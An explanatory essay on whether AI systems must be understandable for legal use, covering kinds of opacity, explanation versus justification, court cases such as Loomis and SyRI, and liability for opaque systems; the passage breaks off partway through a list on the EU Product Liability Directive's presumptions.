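# Must AI be understandable before law and society can trust it? Transparency before and after a system is designed

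## What it means to understand an AI system

AI transparency is the openness of AI systems to the people who build, use or regulate them, or who live with their results. It covers both how a system turns inputs into outputs and how its makers designed, tested and governed it. In the 1990s, computer scientists were working on programs that could explain their results to users, and the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on "explainable AI" from 2017 to 2021. Lawyers and regulators took up the subject as banks, employers and courts began to use AI in decisions about people. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt counts transparency among the most common principles in AI ethics frameworks from governments, companies and civil society groups.

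People disagree about how much of this openness law needs. Regulators approve medicines based on clinical trials, even when nobody knows precisely how a drug works. In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) accepts that reasoning for medicine but not for legal decisions, which require assessing the individual case. The question is difficult partly because "understanding" a system can mean several things, and people may understand a system in one sense but barely understand it in another.

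### Written rules and trained models

In traditional software, a programmer writes the rules. A lending program might contain the line "if the applicant has missed more than one payment, refuse", and anyone who can read the program can find that line and ask who put it there and why. In *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) say that in the simplest systems each decision follows one path through a tree of IF … THEN steps, and a person can describe that path as the reasoning behind the decision.

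In machine learning, the developer instead chooses a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and supplies past cases whose outcomes are known, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. The training program computes a prediction for a past case, measures how far it is from the real outcome, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many cases until the predictions stop improving. The calculation with its final weights is the trained model. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) says that neural networks, the most prominent kind of trained model, "create and learn their own internal rules from data".

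A loan application shows what this changes. Ana, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a loan, and the bank scores her with this formula:

score = 0.5 + 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt − 1.0 × missed payments

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 0. Ana earns €30,000, owes €20,000 and has missed two payments. Her score is 0.5 + 2.4 − 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.3, so the bank refuses her. The standard function 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns a score *s* into an estimated probability of repayment. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and Ana's −0.3 to about 43%.

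The four numbers in the formula came from training. No one at the bank decided that a missed payment should lower the score by exactly 1.0. Still, anyone with a calculator can work out that the missed payments took 2.0 off Ana's score, more than her debt did, and that her income did not make up the difference. So training alone does not make a model unreadable. An inherently interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation.

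Suppose the bank instead uses a neural network, which also puts Ana's chance of repayment at 43%. A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer on. A network with Ana's three inputs and three intermediate ("hidden") layers of a thousand units each has 2,007,001 adjustable numbers. The bank can print all these numbers along with the code, which is short and would look much the same for a network that recognises cats. An engineer can then recompute the 43% exactly. But no line of the printout contains the bank's policy on missed payments. The effect of missed payments is spread across thousands of weights and varies with the applicant's income and debt.

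The computer scientist Tim Miller attributes the problem to the hidden units. Each represents a combination of other variables arrived at in training, and none has a label that a person could read. Translating the network into rules may not help. Reed and colleagues give the example of an image system whose recovered rules might all take the form "if the pixel at this address has a colour value above N, then …", which is accurate but meaningless to a person. An analyst could still map the behaviour of a network with only three inputs by feeding it thousands of invented applicants, but with hundreds of inputs there are far too many combinations to try.

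A system can be too large to understand even when its form is familiar. Reed and colleagues note that developers of all but the simplest rule-based systems are likely to generate the rules by machine learning, for instance by combining parts of two existing rule sets and keeping the new sets that perform better. The result is still a tree of IF … THEN steps, but it may have millions of paths, and no human wrote it. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, said of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that how and why they behave in certain ways "is often difficult to predict, even for developers".

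### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to someone who cannot see or follow how it reaches its outputs. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. These are the parts of the process that bear on what one can know about its result. Because the definition names a person and a time, the same system can be clear to an engineer and opaque to Ana, or opaque to a court in January and clear to it by June.

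Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* separated three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the scale and form of machine learning models. Legal writers have largely kept her division. Chesterman distinguishes proprietary, complex and natural opacity, while Ignacio Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, distinguishes deliberate secrecy, a literacy gap and technical complexity. The division is useful because each source allows a different remedy.

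*Secrecy.* If Ana's bank keeps its formula to itself, the formula is opaque to her even though it is simple. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", meaning that the institution could find out the reasons and give them but chooses not to. The remedy is an order to disclose, and the dispute is over whether the institution has a good reason to refuse. Cofone discusses UnitedHealth, a US health insurer whose subsidiary used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company fought for years to limit what it had to reveal. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over internal documents, including policies, staff training materials, employee performance records, and papers showing how its internal AI review board worked. The court did not require it to publish source code. Some of the most telling evidence required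 no technical insight, such as a US Senate investigation's finding that the insurer's denial rate for such care had more than doubled after the system went live.

Institutions usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will "game" a system they understand. Cofone replies that gaming is a danger only if people can easily change a criterion without really improving their standing. Ana's formula mostly does not meet these conditions. If she learns that missed payments count against her and starts to pay on time, she has become a better borrower. He accepts that trade secrecy has more weight in competitive consumer markets, but it gives a vendor no reason to withhold error rates.

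*Lack of expertise.* Suppose the bank sends Ana the formula, including the exponential function. She may still not understand it, though any statistician could explain it in a few minutes. Courts and governments constantly face this problem in fields such as medicine and engineering, and they call experts. This remedy is sound but limited, since an overseer who depends on an expert may end up deferring to an authority they cannot evaluate. Reed and colleagues therefore propose a practical test for legal purposes, which is whether the person entitled to ask the question can understand the answer. If not, the system is a black box for that person, even if its developers understand it.

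*Scale and form.* Neither remedy works for the neural network. Even if a court orders the bank to hand over two million numbers and an expert confirms that they yield 43%, Ana still has no reason for the refusal. Chesterman sees three possible responses: finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine-made decisions have no explanation, or barring machines from making certain decisions. Cofone is less pessimistic and argues that "partial explanation isn't no explanation", because engineers can still describe what data went in, how often the system errs and how they tested it. The two positions are closer than they look, because Chesterman has in mind the reason for a particular decision, whereas Cofone's disclosures concern the system's record over many decisions. Ana could learn from an error rate how often the network is wrong about applicants in general, but not whether it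 was wrong about her.

The three sources often occur together, and an institution with something to hide has a motive to present secrecy as complexity. A vendor who says "it's too complex" when asked about error rates has not answered the question.

Müller adds a category, "deep opacity", that none of these remedies addresses. He calls opacity "standard", or black-box, when the analysts themselves do not know what a system does, and deep when they cannot possibly know what it might do. His examples concern privacy. Nobody can say today what a dataset will reveal once someone joins it to another or applies a method not yet invented, and he notes that many datasets their owners judged safe to publish later turned out to identify individuals. He therefore argues that a person cannot give fully informed consent to such use of her data, because she would need to know its main implications. Deep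 opacity comes from the data rather than from a neural network, so Ana would face it even if her bank used only the four-number formula.

### Interpretability, transparency, explanation and justification

Writers on the subject use these words loosely, and Mittelstadt warns that the field has no agreed definitions. The differences between the words matter a good deal in court disputes.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. Mittelstadt gives two measures of it. By the stricter measure, a model is fully interpretable if a human can grasp the full set of causes of a given output. By the other, it is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict what it will do. Ana's formula passes both. A neural network fails the first but might partly pass the second, because a loan officer who has watched it for years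 may guess most of its outputs without any idea how it arrives at them.

Transparency is broader than interpretability. For Mittelstadt, it concerns how people designed, tested and govern a system, so it requires information about institutions as well as models. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, uses the word for both the inner logic of a model and a process that is open to inspection. In a shorter companion paper, *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) add that transparency includes access to raw information "whether or not the information is understandable". Interpretability and transparency can therefore each exist without the other. Ana's formula is interpretable even if the bank hides it and so provides no transparency. If a bank instead publishes its network's weights,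 training data and test results, it is highly transparent, but its model remains uninterpretable.

An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced an output. Computer scientists also use the word for a simpler model that they build to imitate the original. Mittelstadt objects to this usage because, in his view, the imitation is a tool from which people must still derive explanatory statements about the original. He also distinguishes between explaining a model's functioning, or what goes on inside it, and explaining its behaviour, or what led to a certain output. An account of behaviour can be useful without a complete account of functioning.

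A justification is an account of why a decision is right under the rules that govern it. Müller observes that people who ask "why?" after a refusal want reasons as well as causes. Ana's formula explains her refusal completely but does not justify it. It implies, for example, that one missed payment weighs as much as €12,500 of yearly income. The formula cannot settle whether that exchange is fair, whether the bank may lawfully use these three items, or whether Ana really missed two payments or another customer's record ended up in her file, because the arithmetic is the same in every case. Interpretability does help in one respect, because a critic who can read the exchange rate can challenge it, whereas the neural network has no single rate to read.

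Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers a whole system, for example that each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 1.0. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that Ana's two missed payments took 2.0 off her score and that she would have been above the line without them. For a formula, the global explanation contains every local one. But with a complex model, a person may be able to say which items mattered for Ana without being able to describe how the system treats everyone. Mittelstadt thinks that a person can hold an entire model in mind only if it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions between them. People may be able to understand only part of a larger model, such as one branch of a decision tree.

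The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes a related distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*, its guidance to organisations. Explaining the process means showing that the organisation took proper care throughout design and use, while explaining the outcome means setting out the reasoning behind one result in everyday language. Ana's bank could explain its process conscientiously and still have little to tell her about the reasoning behind her result.

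### Before design, before use and in use

What people can understand about a system depends partly on when they seek that understanding. Pre-design transparency is understanding that people secure through choices they make before or while building a system. Ana's bank practises it when it writes down that the model's purpose is to predict repayment, chooses a short formula and records where the training data came from. Post-design transparency is understanding that people obtain from a finished system, for instance when the bank uses a post hoc method, which is a separate technique for explaining a model after training, on its neural network. Mittelstadt draws a similar line between "intrinsic" and "post hoc" interpretability. Pre-design transparency is broader than intrinsic interpretability because it includes purposes and records as well as the model's form.

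Lawyers often use a similar-sounding pair of terms with a different meaning. In *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, Chris Reed (2018) distinguishes *ex ante* from *ex post* transparency according to whether it comes before or after a decision. Ex ante transparency requires an account, before anyone relies on the system, of how it will decide, while ex post transparency comes from looking back at what the technology did in a case that has already occurred. If a bank tests a finished network on invented applicants before putting it to use, the test is therefore both post-design and ex ante.

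Reed argues that ex post transparency is often achievable and is enough where the main aim is to compensate victims of wrong decisions. Ex ante transparency is harder, and he would have regulators require it only where a system puts fundamental rights at risk or where society needs reassurance that it is safe. In a later paper, Reed, Grieman and Early explain why it is harder. After the event, an investigator has to account for only one set of inputs and one output. Beforehand, a single coherent explanation has to fit every path the system might take, and small changes in the inputs can lead to very different results. Such an explanation may not exist, so they conclude that requiring one before a system can be used would often amount to banning it.

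That conclusion applies to explanations in the form of a story. A regulator can learn other things about a finished model before anyone uses it. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) builds its account of regulation around this stage, the second of three in its timeline. Its main example is a lender. Its "ex-ante" stage ends when training begins, so it is narrower than Reed's.

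| Moment | What Ana's bank does | Transparency | Reed's term | Gillis and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during design | Sets the purpose, the permitted inputs and the type of model | Pre-design | Ex ante | Ex-ante (before training) |
| Finished, not yet in use | Tests and examines the trained model | Post-design | Ex ante | Ex-interim |
| In use | Refuses Ana and has to answer her | Post-design | Ex post | Ex-post |

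Human decision-making often has no such middle moment. A bank cannot put ten thousand trial applicants before a new loan officer and record her decision on each, but it can do this with a model. Scrutiny at this point also separates a lender's conduct from its luck. If many borrowers default in a recession, the defaults alone do not show that the lender was reckless, but examining its model in light of what it knew at the time might. The drawback is that the regulator may need the training data and the skill to evaluate a complicated procedure.

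Gillis and colleagues also point out that a rule can be checked at a different moment from the one it governs. A legislature might forbid Ana's bank to train its model on applicants' ethnicity. That rule governs the first moment, but a regulator could check it when the bank applies for a licence, when the model is finished, or only after refused applicants complain. Waiting for complaints saves the regulator work, since it then examines only the models that seem to have done harm, but by then the bank has already turned people down.

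## The argument that law cannot rely on decisions nobody can explain

Ana's bank lends its own money and may refuse her for many reasons. A court that imprisons someone, or a public school that dismisses a teacher, uses power that the law gave it, and lawyers expect it to say why. Theshaya Naidoo, in *From Black Box to Open Court*, argues that AI which nobody can interpret undermines the legal principle of "reasoned decisions", and with it the accountability of judges and public trust in the courts. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

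1. Anyone who uses legal power over a person must have reasons for doing so.
2. The reasons they give must be the real grounds of the decision.
3. The person must be able to answer those reasons.
4. Nobody can know the real grounds on which an opaque system reached its output.
5. So a decision that rests on such an output lacks something that law requires.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first four statements. The conclusion covers only decisions that rest on the output, and it leaves open whether something else could make up for the missing explanation.

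### Why law asks for reasons

Giving reasons serves four purposes in law, according to *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023). First, it improves decisions. A judge who must write down why she is sending someone to prison has to work slowly and carefully, and may find that she cannot defend the outcome she first favoured. Second, it supports due process, the guarantee that the state will give a person notice and a hearing before taking away something important. A person who knows the grounds for a decision can prepare a rebuttal and judge whether to appeal, and the appeal court has a record to review. Third, giving reasons shows respect for the person, which matters even when she has no further appeal. Fourth, it gives the decision-maker authority, since people more readily accept rulings from a body that explains its decisions.

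The three then ask whether software that explains a model's outputs to the people affected could serve the same purposes, and they think it mostly could not. A duty to give reasons improves human decisions partly because people worry about their reputation, their colleagues and being reversed on appeal, but these pressures don't act on a model. Current techniques also do little for due process, because they give an expert a clue about what drove an output, which a lay person can do little with. The three also doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy. The only purpose machine explanations serve well is supporting authority, and this worries them most. People comply more readily with a computer system that offers a justification, even an empty one, and language models can write fluent explanations for wrong answers. An explanation might therefore make Ana more willing to accept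 a bad refusal without helping her fight it.

It is true that a model does not worry, but the people who choose the model, its data and its permitted inputs might be more careful if they had to defend those choices. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues expect the effect on designers and deployers to be small, but they offer no evidence for that and say that it needs more study.

However, law does not always require reasons. Jurors can convict someone without explaining why. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues reply that law restrains jurors in other ways, such as making them deliberate with one another. This reply preserves the general idea but weakens the opening premise to the claim that legal power must rest on reasons or on another safeguard that serves the same purpose. The weaker premise is easier to defend, but it also allows supporters of testing to argue that thorough testing is such a safeguard.

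### Stated reasons and real ones

Courts expect more explanation from judges than from juries. In Wisconsin, a judge misuses her discretion if she passes sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". The Wisconsin Supreme Court repeated that phrase, from a 1971 case, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been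 utilized". She sentenced him to a total of six years of initial confinement and five of supervision for the two offenses.

At sentencing, the judge named the COMPAS scores among his reasons. When Loomis challenged their use, the judge said he would have passed the same sentence if the report had never mentioned COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. It could not directly check whether the scores had influenced him, only whether he had explained the other factors and whether they supported the sentence.

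In practice, the law requires the stated reasons to be good enough to justify the decision, and largely presumes that the judge acted on them. A Wisconsin defendant can still overturn a sentence by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the judge relied on an improper factor such as race. But the premise about "real grounds" is too strong if it means a true account of what caused the decision. It is more defensible as a demand for sincerity, meaning that someone with the power to decide has actually weighed the matter and stands behind the reasons given.

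A South African case of July 2026, *FJL v TGO*, concerned a judgment that may have failed this test. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, by the lawyer Dario Milo (2026), describes how two parents disagreed about whether their children should move from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge decided for the mother and ordered that the children stay where they were while the father sought permission to appeal. Three judges of the Johannesburg High Court unanimously upheld that order. One of them, Ingrid Opperman, wrote a concurring judgment, partly about 11 errors in the acting judge's judgment, including wrong citations, misquotations and a case that does not exist. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it.

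Opperman wrote that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, this would have breached section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. A judgment has to be the judge's own considered view, and "Judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent." Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) calls this one of the first pieces of South African case law on the subject. The mother would have won the appeal without Opperman's remarks, but they show that a judge can agree with a result and still object to how a colleague may have reached it.

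She did not object to assistance itself. Milo recalls that in 1999, as a trainee, he wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed to such help, and said that what mattered was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. Parties can consent to even more assistance. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes. The AI drafts the award and a trained human finalises it. People who choose this are in a different position from a defendant who cannot choose the judge.

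*Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, by the technology blogger rawveg (2026), describes stricter rules proposed by India's Supreme Court. The court published the draft for consultation in June 2026, when the country's courts had a backlog of more than 56 million cases. Courts could use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and similar work. They could not use it to adjudicate, sentence or produce risk scores of any kind, including predictions of reoffending and assessments of a witness's credibility, and no authority could relax these bans. The draft would therefore rule out the trial judge's use of a risk score in Loomis's case. As reported, the ban makes no exception for a scoring formula that anyone can read, so it rests on a view about who should judge people and would still apply if researchers made AI systems understandable.

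### The chance to answer

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, raised the question of how much a person needs to know to respond to a decision. It concerned EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that rated teachers by comparing the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. In some years the rating made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

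SAS treated the program as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but said it would not promptly correct them. It would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district to change one teacher's score, and this might have altered everyone else's. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the other scores to be sure of her own.

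Under federal case law, a public school teacher facing dismissal must learn the cause "in sufficient detail so as to enable him to show any error". The Houston judge followed a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers. The government had dismissed them because urine tests showed traces of cocaine, but the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had cross-examined the laboratory's director, but the appeal court held that they also needed the chance to run their own test. The Houston judge concluded that the teachers needed the same chance. He would not order SAS to reveal its secrets, and wrote that the remedy was to overturn the policy instead.

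The district had asked him to reject all the claims before trial. He let the claim about fair procedure proceed, so his ruling was not a final judgment. He rejected the others, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So he was more willing to accept a crude measure than one that nobody could check. The district then settled, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) reposted in *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge the scores.

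The ruling supports only a right to verify a score. For the claim about fair procedure, the judge defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly, by its own method and from the right data. A person can check that without understanding the method. The air traffic controllers did not need to know chemistry to ask a second laboratory to repeat the test, and an expert could likewise recompute the network's 43% for Ana. Even an unreadable neural network could therefore satisfy this right if its owner gave the expert access to it. Ana would still have no way to argue that the network gave her missed payments too much weight. She also could not rely on this right against a private lender, whose duties have to come from other law because the constitutional guarantee binds only the state.

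### Secret models and unreadable ones

In the Houston case, SAS kept its method and data secret. Similarly, Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, would not disclose how the tool weighed its factors, and Loomis argued that he therefore could not check its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge. He could also check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, such as a count of 12 earlier arrests. But checking those facts would not have shown him whether the tool weighed them correctly, just as Ana could confirm her income, debt and missed payments without learning how much each one counts.

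The court also restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may weigh them when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but not as the deciding factor, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Each report must carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about racial disparities. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a court may "consider" COMPAS but would violate due process if it were to "rely" on it.

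This compromise is hard to apply, because a score is of little use unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, it has made the difference for that defendant. The court also admitted the tool without learning how it worked. Justice Abrahamson, in another concurrence, recalled that the judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides about this and got few answers. The court had also refused, without comment, Northpointe's offer to file a brief. She cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. If that is right, the task may never have needed a tool that judges could not understand. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* page records.

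The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerned a Dutch government system that linked records from as many as 17 categories of data to flag people for investigation for welfare or tax fraud. A flagged person could stay on a register for up to two years without knowing it. The government said SyRI used only "a simple decision tree", but it would not disclose the tree or its indicators, even to the judges, because citizens might then adjust their conduct. The court said it therefore could not assess whether the description was correct. It ruled that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and that the legislation breached the right to private life and had no binding effect.

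Secrecy was the obstacle here too, but the court also touched on the harder problem. It quoted an advisory opinion from the Dutch Council of State, which warned that officials who use a self-learning system do not understand why it finds a link, and so cannot properly justify what they do. But the court assumed that SyRI did not use such methods at the time, and noted only that the legislation allowed them.

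Of the four cases, only *Ligue des droits humains* deals directly with systems that nobody can follow. It concerned an EU directive that requires member states to process large amounts of data about air passengers. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but limited the powers it grants to what is "strictly necessary", according to the press release on the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The directive requires states to compare passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The court read this as excluding self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), one reason was that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had picked out a passenger. That could deprive the passenger of the right to effective judicial protection under the EU's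 Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The court's reasoning closely follows the numbered argument that when the grounds for a decision are unknown, the person it affects cannot answer them. Its value as precedent is limited because the court was interpreting one directive with unusual wording, and it ruled out systems that rewrite their own criteria. A network whose weights stay fixed after training, like the one at Ana's bank, does not clearly fit that description, although the worry about unknown grounds applies to it just as much.

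A statute could also block opaque systems directly, by requiring reasons that their users cannot supply. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says this already happens. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that people's inability to see inside models is, for some applications, "literally a legal blocker to their adoption". His only example is mortgage assessments, "where decisions are legally required to be explainable", and he names no statute or country. A duty to explain a refusal blocks a model only if the lender cannot produce an explanation that the particular statute accepts. Amodei also gives a separate reason why firms avoid AI in high-stakes finance, which is that they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. That concern about reliability would remain even if no law required explanations. He has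 a commercial interest in the subject, and says Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage in industries that put a premium on explanations.

### The charge of a double standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A scan of a judge's brain would explain her ruling no better than a printout of weights explains a network's output. She may not know what moved her, and her written reasons may be a sincere rationalisation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court itself observed that officials make many criminal justice decisions "without consideration of tested facts of any kind", often on a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice, and it wanted judges to have better information. If law accepts judges and rejects a machine for the same fault, it seems to apply a double standard, especially since a model is easier to test than a judge.

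The objection succeeds against the version of the argument that says law requires a complete and true account of what caused each decision. No judge could meet that standard. Loomis's case shows that courts do not hold judges to it, so they cannot fairly hold machines to it.

But a judge's reasons commit her as well as report her thinking. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who pointed out that a reason is typically broader than the decision it supports. If a judge says that two missed court dates justify refusing bail, lawyers can hold her to that in the next case, and a higher court can tell her she is wrong. An explanation of a network's output does not bind the network in this way. The bank might tell Ana that it rejected her application because of two missed payments, and the network might then approve someone else with two missed payments because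 her other details differed. That could be sensible, but Ana could not tell from her explanation whether it was.

People can also question a human decision-maker. Loomis's judge had to explain at a later hearing what part the scores had played. In Texas, a teacher facing dismissal may cross-examine every adverse witness, but nobody could usefully cross-examine the district about a score that it had not calculated and could not check. When the law lets people such as jurors decide without giving reasons, it restrains them in other ways. An even-handed rule would also restrain the machine, though not necessarily by requiring an explanation; in the air traffic controllers' case, the restraint would have been a second test.

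Scale complicates the comparison. A jury decides one case, but Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012, so a hidden flaw could have affected defendants in every county. However, a flaw repeated thousands of times is easier to detect by testing than a prejudice that one judge shows occasionally.

It also matters which human the machine would replace. The replies to the objection are strong for sentencing, where a judge must give reasons in open court and a higher court can review them. They are much weaker for a decision such as which benefit claimants an inspector should visit first, because the inspector may choose on a hunch and never tell anyone why. A published and well-tested model could be easier to challenge than that hunch, even if nobody fully understood how the model worked.

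## Fault, causation and proof when a system cannot be explained

A person who seeks compensation usually has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Fault may mean that the defendant intended the result, or should have foreseen it and taken more care. Lawyers prove this with testimony, emails and memos, and with common sense about how people behave. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argues that these methods fail when an opaque system makes the decision. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a neural network, and the people who built it may not have known what it would do.

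Marta, an invented accountant, has a two-year gap in her CV from when she looked after a child. She applies for a job she is well qualified for. The employer has bought a hiring filter, a neural network that its vendor trained on the CVs and later careers of past applicants. The filter gives Marta 52 out of 100, and the employer interviews only people who score at least 60. She suspects that the network lowers scores for career gaps, which are more common among women.

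### Intent and causation

Bathaee sorts the intent tests in American law into three kinds. Under the first, a court considers whether the defendant wanted the forbidden effect. The owner of a trading program may have told it only to maximise profit, and may not know that it does so by manipulating the market. Marta's employer likewise asked for good accountants and never mentioned women. Under the second, a court examines the reasons for a decision, and the employer can offer none beyond the 52. The third kind requires the claimant to show intent before the case can go any further. Under the US Constitution, someone who claims that a neutral-looking government policy discriminates must prove that officials intended it to discriminate. If Marta had applied to a public agency, a constitutional claim could fail at that stage.

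Bathaee divides causation tests into two groups. The first limits liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, so that people know which precautions to take. If the vendor could not predict that its network would penalise career gaps, Bathaee thinks this test fails. The second group requires a minimum connection between the wrong and the injury. Marta would have to show that the gap, and not something else in her CV, led to the rejection.

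The more opaque the system, the worse the tests fail. In Bathaee's terms, a system is a strong black box if nobody can work out, even afterwards, which inputs decided an output or how they rank in importance. With a weak black box, an analyst can get a rough ranking by probing the system. Suppose a court lets Marta's expert run the filter. He fills the gap in her CV with two more years in her last job, and the score rises to 64. The altered CV also shows more experience, but he could try other versions to separate the two effects. He would then have good evidence that she was denied an interview because of the gap, without having to understand the model's weights. Experts can run this kind of test on most models if they have access, so strong black boxes may be rarer than Bathaee's argument suggests. Bathaee calls the two categories idealisations.

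Marta still has not proved that she would have been hired. If 30 people passed the filter and the employer hired one of them, her chance may have been only one in 30. She would have the same difficulty if a human recruiter had rejected her.

The expert's test also doesn't show what the employer intended, but Marta may not need to prove that. US federal employment law and EU equality law both allow claims against a practice that disadvantages women without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the European Court of Justice considered a Danish company's pay system so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. The court held that once a woman showed that women's average pay was lower, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. Bathaee's argument is stronger in criminal and securities law, where the most serious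 liability often depends on intent.

### Judging people by their precautions

One response is to judge conduct by objective standards, as many areas of law already do, rather than by anyone's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin recommend this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They warn that rules based on intention might shield the use of AI programs from liability, because the programs do not have intentions as humans do. Under an objective standard, a court in Marta's case would ask what a reasonably careful employer or vendor would have done.

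That question still involves foresight, but of a more general kind. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that responsibility should depend on how each person behaved given what they knew of the system's tendencies. Nobody could have foreseen Marta's 52. But a vendor can hardly be surprised that a network trained on past hiring disadvantages women, since Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". If the vendor never tested for this bias, Marta could call that careless without explaining how the network works.

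Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. If AI merely helps a person decide, courts should mostly apply the usual tests to that person. If it acts alone, liability should be easier to establish, and should depend on how transparent the system is, what limits its owners set and how closely they watched it. But a person may be present without being able to judge the output. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) starts from the premise that most existing AI tools assist human decisions. A recruiter who sees only the number "52" cannot tell when it is wrong, so it is hard to call her careless for following it, and it would be odd if her presence reduced the employer's legal risk.

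Bathaee rejects strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even after taking all reasonable care. He argues that people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot predict, and that the risk of liability would drive out small firms. The loss of small firms is a real drawback. The argument about precautions is weaker, because a firm can test more, limit what the system may do or buy insurance without knowing which output will do harm. He himself cites insurance as a classic example of what strict liability encourages.

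### The EU's presumptions

The EU imposes liability without fault for defective products, and its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, expressly extends this to software. The directive would not help Marta, because it covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of a job.

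Jonas, another invented claimant, is better placed. He has diabetes, and a neural network in his insulin pump sets his doses. One night the pump delivers far too much insulin and he ends up in hospital. He does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. He does have to prove that the pump was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused his injury. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier in four steps:

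1. Jonas presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, such as hospital records and the pump's dose history. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The court keeps this to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and can order the manufacturer to present the material in an easily understandable way.
2. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose. It also does so if Jonas shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the overdose.
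3. Once Jonas has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if such a defect typically leads to that kind of injury.
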